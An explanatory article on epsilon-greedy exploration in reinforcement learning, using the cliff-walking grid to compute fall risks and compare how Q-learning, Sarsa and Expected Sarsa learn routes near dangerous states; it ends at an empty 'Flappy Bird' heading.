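# Epsilon-greedy exploration and what agents learn near dangerous states

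## The epsilon-greedy rule and the cliff-walking example

Epsilon-greedy exploration is a rule for choosing actions in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. On most steps the agent takes the action it currently rates best, but with a small probability ε, set by the designer, it picks an action at random. The random steps let the agent learn about actions it would otherwise neglect, but they also sometimes make it take the worst available action, which is disastrous in some states. In those states, ε determines how often the agent comes to harm while it learns and, under some learning rules, which behaviour it ends up with.

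Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), shows both effects on a small grid with a cliff along one side.

### The grid

Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a software version of the textbook example, has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts at S in one bottom corner and has to reach the goal, G, in the other. The ten cells between them, marked C, are the cliff.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
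.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

On each step the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Every step brings a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which brings −100 and sends the agent back to S. The attempt continues after a fall and ends only when the agent reaches G.

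In reinforcement learning terms, the *state* is the cell the agent occupies. The agent chooses a move in 37 of these cells, the three upper rows plus S. The four possible moves are the *actions*. An *episode* is one run from S to G, including any falls along the way. The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Many problems discount later rewards, multiplying each by a further factor just below 1 for every step of delay, but the textbook version of cliff walking does not. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

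The *action value*, usually written Q, is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a stated policy afterwards. Suppose the agent is directly above the last cliff cell, one column short of the goal, and will always take the shortest safe route after its next move. Moving right and then down reaches the goal in two steps, so "right" has a value of −2. "Up" and "left" each add two steps, one away and one back, so their value is −4. "Down" gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to S, 13 steps from the goal by the safe route, so its value is −113. The *greedy action* is the one with the highest estimated value, here "right". A learning agent has only estimates of these values, which it revises as it receives rewards, and early in training they can be badly wrong.

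Three routes matter for everything that follows. Counting cells gives their lengths.

| Route | Steps | Return without a fall | Dangerous states on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge of the cliff | 13 | −13 | 11 |
| One row higher | 15 | −15 | 1 |
| Along the top row | 17 | −17 | 1 |

A *dangerous state* is one in which at least one available action leads directly to a disaster. The grid has eleven of them: the ten cells just above the cliff, where moving down goes over the edge, and S, where moving right does. Every route includes S. The edge route also passes through the other ten, while the two longer routes avoid them. An agent must move down at least twice to fall from the middle row and at least three times from the top row.

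An agent that never moves at random should walk along the cliff edge, which is the shortest route and is safe if every step goes as intended. The choice is less obvious for an agent that sometimes moves at random, and the common learning rules lead to different paths.

### The rule as a formula

Write n for the number of actions available in state s, and π(a|s) for the probability that the agent takes action a there. The epsilon-greedy rule is then:

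π(a|s) = 1 − ε + ε/n, if a is the greedy action

π(a|s) = ε/n, for each other action

The first line includes ε/n because a random draw covers all n actions, including the greedy one. With ε = 0.1 and the grid's four moves, the agent goes straight to the greedy action on 90% of steps and draws at random on the other 10%, which adds 2.5% to each move. The greedy action therefore gets 92.5% in total, and each of the other three gets 2.5%. The agent departs from its greedy choice on only 7.5% of steps, even though its exploration rate is 10%.

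This is the formula in Sutton and Barto, and it is still used, for example in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Some work instead leaves the greedy action out of the random draw. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) uses ζ for the exploration rate in this variant, so the agent takes the best action with probability 1 − ζ and one of the others with probability ζ. With four actions and a rate of 0.1, the agent in this variant takes the greedy action 90% of the time and each other action 3.3% of the time.

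With four actions, an agent beside a cliff is a third more likely to step off on any given step under the ζ convention than under the usual one at the same nominal rate. An ε of 0.1 in the usual convention therefore matches a ζ of 0.075. At a rate of 1, the usual rule picks uniformly among all actions, while the ζ version never takes the best one. The ζ convention can therefore be used to study behaviour that actively avoids the goal. All figures from here on use the usual convention, which includes the greedy action in the random draw.

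The agent also needs a rule for choosing between actions with equal estimates. Sutton and Barto allow any way of breaking ties, including at random; the 2025 multi-agent paper takes the action with the smallest index, which it describes as common practice. On the cliff grid, the rule matters from the first step. If all estimates start at zero, all four moves tie, and an agent that breaks ties at random has a one in four chance of stepping off the cliff, whatever its ε. In Gymnasium's numbering "up" comes first, so an agent that takes the smallest index goes up unless it explores and picks another move.

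When epsilon-greedy explores, it ignores how bad each action is. In the cell above the last piece of cliff, "up" (value −4) and "down" (value −113) each have a 2.5% chance of being chosen. Sutton and Barto make the general complaint that epsilon-greedy tries non-greedy actions "indiscriminately", with no preference for those that are nearly as good as the best or whose value is still uncertain. Even after the agent has learned the right values and "down" is never its greedy action in that cell, it still steps off the cliff from there one time in forty.

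### Why explore at all

Without exploration, an agent can settle permanently on a worse action. Consider a problem with a single state and two buttons, where button A always gives a reward of 1 and button B always gives a reward of 2. The agent starts with an estimate of 0 for each and breaks the tie by pressing A. Its estimate for A rises to 1 while its estimate for B stays at 0, so a purely greedy agent keeps pressing A forever and never learns that B is better.

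With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent presses the non-greedy button on 5% of presses, so it first tries B after about 20 presses on average. It then learns that B gives a reward of 2 and switches to it. After that, it averages 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95 per press, slightly below the maximum of 2, because it still presses A 5% of the time.

If B's payment is −100 instead of 2, exploration makes the agent do much worse. It learns that B is terrible the first time it tries it, but still presses B on 5% of steps. Its average is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 per press, compared with 1 for the greedy agent that never learned anything about B. The agent can't know beforehand which of the two problems it is in.

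Sutton and Barto ran a larger version of the first problem with 2,000 randomly generated tasks, each with ten actions and noisy rewards and lasting 1,000 steps. The greedy learner found the best action in only about a third of the tasks. In the others, its first samples of the best action happened to give low rewards, and it never returned to that action. Its reward levelled off at about 1 per step, out of a possible 1.55. With ε = 0.1 the learner usually found the best action earlier than with ε = 0.01, but it never chose that action more than 91% of the time, the limit the formula gives for ten actions (90% plus a tenth of 10%). The learner with ε = 0.01 improved more slowly but would eventually overtake it.

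The benefit of exploration depends on the task, and in cliff walking it is rather small. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) compares agents at ε = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on a similar cliff grid, all using Q-learning, a common rule for updating the estimates. The agent at ε = 0 converged to an optimal policy, and raising ε made performance worse because it led to more falls. The paper's explanation is that the grid has only one rewarding state, so the agent cannot get stuck on a second-best goal. With both a small and a large reward, some randomness could help the agent find the large one.

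A further reason is that every reward in the standard grid is negative, so estimates that start at zero are too optimistic. Each action the agent tries then looks worse than the ones it has not tried, so even a purely greedy agent tries the alternatives. Sutton and Barto treat optimistic starting values as an exploration method in its own right, though only a temporary one. They would also have solved the greedy agent's problem with the two buttons. With both estimates starting at 5, the agent would have pressed A, lowered its estimate for A, then pressed B and kept pressing it.

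So the cliff grid is a somewhat unfair test of random exploration, since it shows the harm clearly but hides most of the benefit. It is still a good way to measure the harm.

### Where the rule came from

Accounts of the rule's origin differ slightly. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits the name "ε-greedy" to a 1996 paper by Sutton and lists "max-random" and "pseudo-stochastic" as other names, citing Caironi and Dorigo (1994) and Christopher Watkins (1989). Sutton and Barto think Watkins may have been the first to use the method, in his doctoral thesis, but add that the idea is so simple that somebody probably used it earlier.

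Watkins submitted the thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, in May 1989. It also introduced Q-learning and the term "action value". In his recollections on Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* page, he describes how he came to Q-learning but does not claim to have invented the epsilon-greedy rule. He also shows a teaching example in which an agent, halfway through learning on a grid of 500 by 500 cells at ε = 0.1, has visibly fallen into habitual, roundabout paths. He concludes that reinforcement learning supplies only half an algorithm, and that "the other half is the control of exploration".

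### Disasters with and without a way back

A fall in the cliff grid carries a large penalty, but the agent is back at S one step later and keeps everything it has learned. Here, a disaster is *recoverable* if the agent can go on acting and learning with the same possibilities open to it, however large the penalty, and *irreversible* if it permanently loses some of those possibilities. A robot that drives off a real ledge and breaks has suffered an irreversible disaster, unless it can be replaced.

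Failures in textbook problems are almost always recoverable. Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that runs its battery flat, takes a penalty of 3, and waits for a person to recharge it. In another of their examples, an agent balances a pole on a cart, and the pole returns to vertical after each failure. Both problems assume that someone or something will rescue the agent.

Ending the episode at a fall does not by itself make the fall irreversible, because the next episode starts afresh. In the version of cliff walking in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a fall gives −100 and ends the episode, reaching the goal gives +100, and the agents trained for 4,000 episodes. But when a fall ends the episode, the size of the penalty needs more care. Suppose the standard grid were changed so that a fall ended the episode and gave a reward of only −5. Stepping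 off the cliff on the first move would then give a return of −5, better than the −13 for walking to the goal, and a competent learner would jump every time. In the standard grid, a fall only sends the agent back to S, so jumping never improves the return.

The distinction matters for epsilon-greedy because the usual justification for random actions is that a bad step now provides information that improves later steps. After an irreversible disaster, there may be no later steps to improve. The rule's mathematical guarantee has the same limitation. Sutton and Barto explain that in problems like the two buttons, an epsilon-greedy agent tries every action infinitely often in the long run, so its estimates converge to the true values. An agent that can break permanently cannot keep trying actions forever, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

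### The rate in training and the rate in evaluation

An agent can have different exploration rates during training and evaluation, and published results can refer to either. Q-learning agents often take random actions during training and are then evaluated with ε = 0, as the neuroscience introduction notes. Designers may also lower the rate gradually over training. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) kept ε fixed throughout training in its cliff-walking experiments but reported the greedy policy's reward. Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking graph plots the rewards agents collected while learning at ε = 0.1, including the penalties for falling off the cliff.

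A greedy evaluation does not measure how often the agent fell during training. An agent that has learned the edge route scores −13, the best possible, whether it fell ten times in training or ten thousand. Those falls may not matter in a simulator, but they do damage when the agent is a machine in a workshop, so the rate of falls during training matters there. An agent that keeps learning after its release, with ε still above zero, also risks falling in use.

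Setting ε to zero removes the agent's own randomness, which is the only randomness in the standard grid. Gymnasium also offers a slippery version, off by default, in which the agent sometimes moves at right angles to the direction it chose. In that version, an agent on the edge route can fall off the cliff even when ε = 0.

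## How often random actions cause a disaster

On the standard grid, an agent that has learned the right values falls only when it randomly picks the wrong move, so the action rule determines its chance of falling.

Write k for the number of actions available in a dangerous state (n in the action rule above) and m for the number that lead straight to a disaster. The agent draws at random with probability ε, and the draw lands on a disastrous action with probability m/k. If the greedy action is safe, then:

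risk on one step = εm/k

To get through n such steps, the agent has to avoid disaster on every one of them. The draws are independent, so the chances of safety multiply:

risk over n steps = 1 − (1 − εm/k)^n

Early in training, the greedy action is often unsafe. If an agent's estimates wrongly rank "down" highest in a cell above the cliff, the agent steps off with probability 92.5% at ε = 0.1. The formulas give the risk that remains after the agent has learned to avoid the cliff, and they don't include the falls that happened while it was learning.

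### The edge route in numbers

On the cliff grid, one of the four moves in each dangerous state is disastrous, so the risk per step is ε/4. The edge route passes through all eleven dangerous states, so it has eleven exposed steps. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives the following table.

| ε | Fall on one exposed step | Fall in one attempt | Falls per completed crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
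| 0.01 | 0.25% | 2.7% | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 1.25% | 13% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 24% | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 43% | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 58% | 1.36 |

The last column accounts for the agent going back to S and trying again after each fall. If an attempt fails with probability p, the agent falls p/(1 − p) times on average before it gets across. At ε = 0.1 that is 0.243/0.757, or about 0.32 falls. At 100 points each, these falls lower the average return by about 32 points, to about −45 not counting any extra steps, compared with −13 for an agent that never explores.

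Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 makes a fall 2.4 times as likely in one attempt, but it more than quadruples the number of falls per crossing, because the agent also fails more often on its second and third attempts.

The calculation leaves out detours. A random step to the left makes the agent cross a dangerous cell twice, and a random bump into the wall at S keeps it beside the cliff for another step. A random step up takes it out of danger for a moment but lengthens the route. If the agent comes straight back down after a random step up, including these effects raises the chance of a fall at ε = 0.1 from 24% to about 26% and lowers the average return to roughly −52.

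Random actions do little harm when they only cause detours. Sutton and Barto have another grid, with a crosswind and no cliff, where the shortest route takes 15 steps. An agent that had learned this route but kept exploring at ε = 0.1 took about 17 steps on average. Exploring at the same rate loses about two points there and more than thirty on the cliff edge.

### The share of actions that are disastrous

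Giving the agent more actions can raise or lower the risk, depending on where the new actions lead. At ε = 0.1, adding a fifth action, "stay put", lowers the risk per exposed step from 2.5% to 2%. Adding the four diagonal moves instead raises the risk to 3.75%, because three of the eight moves from most cells on the edge go over.

On a plank one cell wide with a drop on both sides, two of the four moves are disastrous. At ε = 0.1, an agent walking along it has a 43% chance of falling within eleven steps, the same as on the one-sided edge at ε = 0.2. In the worst case, every action except the greedy one is disastrous, and the risk per step is ε(k − 1)/k, where k is the number of actions. At ε = 0.1, that is 7.5% with four actions and 9.9% with a hundred. If the greedy action is safe, the risk per step never exceeds ε, so a designer can use ε as an upper limit without knowing which other actions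 are dangerous.

These formulas count disasters but don't measure how bad each one is. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) defines a quantity L(s) that accounts for severity. It is the expected return from state s if the agent always acts optimally, minus the expected return if its first action is random and it acts optimally afterwards. The paper describes a large L(s) as the sign of an irreparable outcome, such as falling off a cliff, but a large enough penalty also makes L(s) large when the agent can recover from the fall.

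On the cliff grid, the four values given earlier for the cell above the last piece of cliff (−2, −4, −4 and −113) average −30.75, so L(s) is 28.75 there. One row higher, the best return is −3 and the four moves average −4, so L(s) is 1. A random draw therefore lowers the expected return almost 29 times as much on the edge as it does one row away.

### How distance protects

An agent in the middle row has to move down twice to fall. If it heads back up after the first slip, it falls only by slipping again on the next step, so the risk per cell drops from ε/4 to about (ε/4)². At ε = 0.1, that is one in 1,600 instead of one in 40. From the top row, a fall takes three consecutive slips, and the risk is about one in 64,000 per cell.

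Each extra row adds only two steps to the route and multiplies the risk per cell by ε/4, so it reduces the risk by a larger factor when exploration is rarer. One extra row divides the risk per cell by 400 at ε = 0.01, but only by about 13 at ε = 0.3.

At ε = 0.1, the chance of a fall on the middle route is about 3.1% per attempt, most of it from S, compared with 24% on the edge. The middle route's return is about −18 before detours, so it is clearly better at this ε despite being longer. When ε is low enough, the edge route is better.

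The squared risk depends on what the agent does after the first slip. If its greedy action in the edge row is to continue along the edge, it does not climb back, and one slip near the start of the crossing exposes it to as many as ten dangerous steps. The calculation also assumes that random actions are drawn independently. An exploration method that repeats a random action for several steps would lose most of the protection.

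### When there is no second attempt

If a fall destroys the agent, the relevant measure is its chance of surviving every crossing, rather than the average number of falls per crossing. For N crossings by the edge route, that chance is (1 − ε/4)^(11N).

Even a 1% exploration rate can make disaster likely over a training run, because the risk accumulates with every dangerous step the agent takes. At ε = 0.01, the agent has a 97.3% chance of surviving a single crossing, but only about a 50% chance of surviving 25 crossings and about a 6% chance of surviving 100. At ε = 0.05, the chance of surviving 100 crossings is about one in a million.

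To have a 90% chance of surviving 100 edge crossings, the agent would need an ε of about 0.0004. A hundred crossings take 1,300 steps, so it would average about half a random move in the entire run and hardly explore at all. Taking a route farther from the cliff works better here than lowering ε. On the middle route at ε = 0.01, the agent survives 100 crossings about 77% of the time, and it would survive over 99% of the time if S did not touch the cliff.

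With any fixed ε above zero, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero as visits to dangerous states add up. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a general learning problem where the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor what to do or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe.

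As with the two buttons, the agent cannot tell beforehand whether an untried action is safe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No choice of ε helps, because the first action permanently determines the reward. They argue that nearly all of learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error.

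*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about agents with much cleverer ways of choosing when to explore. An *asymptotically optimal* agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it finds itself, in any environment a computer could simulate. To guarantee this, the agent has to keep trying everything forever. Assuming that no course of action in the true environment gives near-maximal reward forever, the paper proves that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction.

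An agent stuck in a trap satisfies the definition, since no action available there would do better. Epsilon-greedy agents mostly fall outside the theorem, because they explore too crudely to be asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent with ε = 1/t at step t may never notice features of its environment that show up only once every 2^t steps. But the mechanism is the same as in the survival formula, where a small chance of ruin keeps recurring. The formula also shows roughly how soon to expect ruin, which the theorem does not.

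### Published comparisons of exploration rates

Few experiments vary ε while holding the learning rule fixed, and most of those measure reward without counting disasters. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* has the cleanest comparison on a cliff task. Its Q-learning agents did worse as ε rose from 0 to 0.1 and 0.2. The grid is ten columns wide, and the rewards are −1 for each step, +50 for reaching the goal, and −100 for a fall, which ends the episode. The agents learned with a step size of 0.05 and no discounting, and the curves are averages of ten simulations.

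If the cliff fills the eight cells between start and goal, the edge route on this grid has nine exposed steps. The formula then gives a fall in about 20% of episodes at ε = 0.1 and 37% at ε = 0.2, which matches the order of the curves. The agent can fall at most once per episode on this grid, so the damage grows more slowly with ε than on the textbook grid.

On the paper's grid with no cliff and two rewards, worth 20 and 50, exploration helped when the step size was 1. It helped less reliably with smaller step sizes, which made all the agents explore more anyway.

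Under greedy evaluation, where exploration is switched off, the exploration rate used in training can seem to make no difference. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, ran Q-learning on a 5 × 5 grid with two pits, at ε = 0.05, 0.3 and 1, for 600 episodes with ten random seeds each. All three settings reached the best possible return of 9.3 when scored this way, including ε = 1, where the agent acted entirely at random during training.

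High exploration rates look much worse when performance is measured with exploration on. *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) ran Expected Sarsa, a learning rule that takes the agent's own random actions into account, on a cliff grid at two rates. At ε = 0.1 it did as well as the best method in the comparison, but at ε = 0.5 it did worse than ordinary Sarsa did at 0.1. A cautious route cannot make up for a rate that high, because the agent often falls at the start. On the standard grid at ε = 0.5, the agent in S moves up 62.5% of the time and steps into the cliff 12.5% of the time. It therefore falls once for every five departures and loses an average of 20 points per episode at S, whichever route it takes afterwards.

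Lowering ε as the agent gains experience helps for the same reason. In *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022), every algorithm earned more on the cliff with ε = 1/√n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to state s, than with a constant 0.1. The falling rate stays above 0.1 until the hundredth visit, so the gain comes later, when the agent almost always acts greedily.

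Outside grids, the evidence is noisier. In *FlapAI Bird*, Vu and Tran (2020) trained agents on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes and the first collision ends the game. The only actions are to flap or not, so wherever one of them leads to a crash, the risk per step is ε/2. Agents lost 1,000 points of reward for a crash. The table gives mean game scores after 8,000 rounds of training. With "backward" updates, the agent learns from the last frame of each game first.

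| Learning rule | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, backward updates | 209.3 | 159.4 |
| Q-learning, forward updates | 67.2 | 63.5 |
| Sarsa, forward updates | 87.6 | 117.3 |

Vu and Tran attribute Q-learning's drop to its birds flying close to the pipes, where a random flap is often fatal, while the Sarsa birds kept to the middle of the gap. This explanation fits the arithmetic above, but the scores are weak evidence for it. At ε = 0, Sarsa and Q-learning are practically the same algorithm, since they differ only in how they treat random actions, yet their scores with forward updates are 20 points apart. Sarsa's 30-point gain at ε = 0.1 could easily be chance too.

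On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, *NFQ2.0* (2025) found no significant difference in learning speed between ε = 0 and ε = 0.1. The agents without random actions were the steadiest late in training, and nine of their policies kept the long-run error below one degree. The paper limits this finding to training with shaped rewards, which guide the agent towards the goal along the way. It also notes that, on a physical machine, a training run without random actions also tests the current policy, which could halve the number of runs.

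*REAP* (2026) found the opposite on a task where a robot must clear objects blocking a target. Raising the exploration probability from 0 to 0.2 lifted the average peak success rate on 40 validation problems from 87.5% to 96.7%, a gain of between three and four problems, and the results varied less between runs. Each setting was run three times. Dead ends were possible in this task, but the agent only received a numerical penalty for them in training, and the success rate did not measure how many it ran into.

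## Why Q-learning and Sarsa learn different paths

At ε = 0.1, an agent on the cliff edge is about eight times as likely to fall in one attempt as an agent one row higher. The route an agent settles on depends on its learning rule, the formula it uses to revise its action values after each step. Q-learning estimates the reward the agent could get if it stopped exploring, while Sarsa estimates the reward it gets while it continues to explore. On the cliff grid, this difference can lead two agents with the same ε to different paths.

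### The three update rules

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′. Each rule moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [target − Q(s, a)]

The *step size* α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, and at α = 1 the target replaces it. The rules differ only in the target:

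Q-learning: target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next

Expected Sarsa: target = r + γ × Σ π(a′|s′) × Q(s′, a′), summed over all actions a′

Here γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 in the textbook cliff problem. If s′ is the goal, only r remains.

Sarsa takes its name from the five items in its update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. It is *on-policy* because it learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including its random actions. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it learns the value of acting greedily while the agent follows an epsilon-greedy policy. Expected Sarsa replaces Sarsa's single next action with an average over all the actions the agent might take, weighted by their probabilities. Sutton and Barto point out that Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning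 if those probabilities come from the greedy policy.

At ε = 0, Sarsa and Q-learning have the same target, with one small exception. In the textbook versions, Sarsa chooses the next action before the update and Q-learning chooses it afterwards. This can matter when the agent bumps into a wall, because the update changes the values of the cell it is still in.

### One update beside the cliff

Suppose an agent in the cell directly above S moves right, into the first cell of the cliff edge, and receives a reward of −1. Suppose also that the values of the moves from the edge cell are already correct for an agent that never explores: −11 for "right", −13 for "up", −13 for "left" and −113 for "down". To revise its value for the move it just made, the agent passes back, or *backs up*, a value from the edge cell.

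| Rule | Value backed up at ε = 0.1 | How often | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −11 | always | −12 |
| Expected Sarsa | −13.65 | always | −14.65 |
| Sarsa | −11 | 92.5% | −12 |
| Sarsa | −13 | 5% | −14 |
| Sarsa | −113 | 2.5% | −114 |

Expected Sarsa's figure comes from the action probabilities: 0.925 × (−11) + 0.025 × (−13 − 13 − 113) = −13.65. Sarsa's targets have the same average, but most are mild and a few are extremely low.

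That makes Sarsa's estimates noisy when the step size is large. If the old estimate is −12 and the agent's next move is "down", one update at α = 0.5 takes the estimate to −63. At α = 0.1 it goes to −22.2, and the agent then needs 16 ordinary updates to bring it back within two points of −12. The two-step detour around the edge lowers the return by only two points, so a single unlucky sample can temporarily reverse the ranking of the routes.

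### How the penalty spreads

Under Q-learning, the penalty for falling stays in the entry for "down". The update to a neighbouring cell uses only the highest of the four values, and −113 is never the highest as long as one safe move is available. The value of "right" in the cell above S therefore stays at −12, however often the agent falls from the next cell along.

Expected Sarsa includes one fortieth of the penalty in every update. The effect is visible after a single update of every action in every cell at ε = 0.1 and α = 1, starting from the values that are correct without exploration.

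| Cell | "Right" before | "Right" after | "Up" before | "Up" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly above S | −12 | −14.65 | −14 | −14.08 |
| First edge cell | −11 | −13.68 | −13 | −13.10 |
| Ninth edge cell | −3 | −5.88 | −5 | −5.10 |
| Last edge cell | −2 | −2.13 | −4 | −4.10 |

One round of updates is enough to change the path. In the cell above S, "up" now has a higher value than "right", so the greedy route moves away from the cliff before reaching the edge. "Up" also has the higher value in the first nine edge cells, because entering one more dangerous cell loses an average of roughly 2.7 to 2.9 points, while the detour loses two. In the last edge cell, "right" still has the higher value because it leads to the cell above the goal, which has no cliff beneath it.

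Further rounds lower the values of states farther back. The value of S drops too, because the cell to its right is cliff. This makes every fall slightly worse, since the agent restarts from S.

A real agent starts with estimates of zero and updates them one move at a time. Zero is too optimistic, so under all three rules the greedy choice eventually sends the agent over the edge from each dangerous state it visits often enough, causing up to eleven falls. A small step size causes additional falls. At α = 0.1, the first fall lowers the estimate for "down" only to about −10. In cells far from the goal, the estimates for the safe moves later drop below −10, and the greedy choice is "down" again.

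### Correct values and repeated falls

At ε = 0.1, a Q-learning agent can learn the exact penalty for falling off the cliff and still fall in about a quarter of its attempts. Its value of −11 for moving right along the edge is correct for an agent that will take the best action from then on, but this agent takes a random action on a tenth of its steps, and the Q-learning target doesn't account for that.

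Once an agent's values are correct, further falls don't change them. When the agent steps off the edge, the update target is −113, which is already the stored value of "down".

Value error and poor behaviour are thus separate problems for Q-learning. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) measured poor behaviour by comparing the value of the agent's current policy with the optimal values. The policies combined a softmax rule, which favours actions with higher estimates but does not always take the highest, with random choice at four exploration rates from ε = 0.01 to 0.1. At lower ε, the agents learned more slowly but ended closer to optimal behaviour. Without either source of randomness, the algorithm did not converge.

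Once the designer switches exploration off, the falls stop, and the edge route that Q-learning has learned is the best one on this grid.

### What each rule converges to

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues proved what Sarsa learns in the long run, both when exploration continues and when it gradually stops (*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, 2000).

| Rule | ε stays fixed above zero | ε falls to zero slowly enough |
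|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Optimal values; the agent still acts at random at rate ε | Optimal values and optimal behaviour |
| Sarsa | Values of the best policy that keeps exploring at rate ε | Optimal values and optimal behaviour |

Q-learning's values converge as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, even if it chooses all its actions uniformly at random. Sarsa's values depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so they reach the optimal values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its policy becomes greedy in the limit. Singh and colleagues call this combination of conditions GLIE, and the exploration schedule has to satisfy it.

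With a fixed ε, Sarsa converges to the best result an agent can achieve if it must keep exploring at that rate. The greedy choices from Q-learning's optimal values generally do not achieve this. Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues (2009) proved in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* that Expected Sarsa converges under the same conditions as Sarsa.

A multi-agent algorithm in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) deliberately uses the fixed-ε limit. It is designed to learn the best outcome under continued exploration, so ε does not need to decrease.

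Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem of three states, two actions ("left" and "right"), and a discount factor of 0.9. Without exploration, "right" is the better action in the middle state, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9 for "left". But "right" leads to a state where one of the actions gives a much lower return. When the agent explores on half its steps, it takes that action often enough that "left" becomes better, by 58.8 to 58.6. The textbook section *13.7 On-Policy Learning* has a similar example with a more typical exploration rate, where an action that is optimal without exploration stops being optimal once the agent acts at random on 20% of steps.

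The proofs come with conditions that matter near dangerous states:

- The agent must store a separate number for each action in each state. Neural networks do not work this way.
- Every state must be reachable from every other. An irreversible disaster breaks this condition.
- The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/n on the nth update satisfies both requirements, but a constant one does not, and Sarsa's estimates then go on fluctuating.
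- The discount factor must be below 1. The textbook cliff has no discounting, though a factor close enough to 1 would leave the ranking of its routes unchanged.

Singh and colleagues call their fixed-ε result "somewhat self-contradictory". The agent explores forever, but its step size shrinks to zero, so it eventually learns nothing from what it finds. In practice, designers often keep the step size constant so that the agent can adapt, and accept some noise as a result.

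### The textbook experiment

Sutton and Barto compared Q-learning and Sarsa on the grid over 500 episodes at ε = 0.1. After an initial period, Q-learning learned the values of the edge route, while Sarsa learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. On their graph of rewards during training, Sarsa levels off at roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning at roughly −50.

The Q-learning figure is close to the −52 calculated for an exploring agent on the edge. Sarsa also falls sometimes, and its falls at S alone lower its score by about 2.7 points per episode.

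Sarsa keeps its advantage only while the agent explores. Sutton and Barto note that both methods would converge to the optimal policy if the designer gradually reduced ε. The Sarsa agent would then move back to the edge, and by the time it settled there, its random steps would be rare.

If ε instead drops straight to zero after an agent has learned the detour, its estimates for the edge cells stay low because it never visits them again. It keeps taking the longer path, even though it no longer makes the random moves that made the edge dangerous.

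### Expected Sarsa and the step size

The worked update suggests that Expected Sarsa should tolerate much larger step sizes than Sarsa. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this on the cliff grid at ε = 0.1, with step sizes from 0.1 to 1. They measured the average return over the first 100 episodes in 50,000 runs and over 100,000 episodes in 10 runs.

| Rule | Over the first 100 episodes | Over 100,000 episodes |
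|---|---|---|
| Expected Sarsa | Best at a step size of 1 | Same return at every step size |
| Q-learning | Best somewhat below 1 | Same return at every step size |
| Sarsa | Best below 1 | Close to Expected Sarsa only at 0.1 |

Expected Sarsa earned more than Sarsa and Q-learning at every step size. On this grid a move always has the same result, so only the agent's choice of next action could make the target vary. Expected Sarsa averages over that choice, so for given estimates its target has no random variation and can safely replace the old estimate completely.

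No step size let Sarsa perform well both at the start and in the long run. At large step sizes, its estimates diverged, and its average performance over 100,000 episodes was worse than over the first 100. At a step size of 0.1, it did well in the long run but learned slowly at first. Near a cliff, slower learning means the agent falls more often before it learns to stay away.

The result for Q-learning surprised the researchers, because its updates have no random variation on this grid either. Their explanation is that Q-learning first finds a path that detours away from the cliff, then gradually improves it until it runs along the edge. A step size slightly below 1 delays that improvement, so the agent earns more in its first 100 episodes.

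Expected Sarsa needs a little more computation per step because it adds up the values of all the actions. This hardly matters with four moves, and Sutton and Barto suggest that, apart from the extra computation, Expected Sarsa may completely dominate both of the other rules.

### Evidence from Flappy Bird

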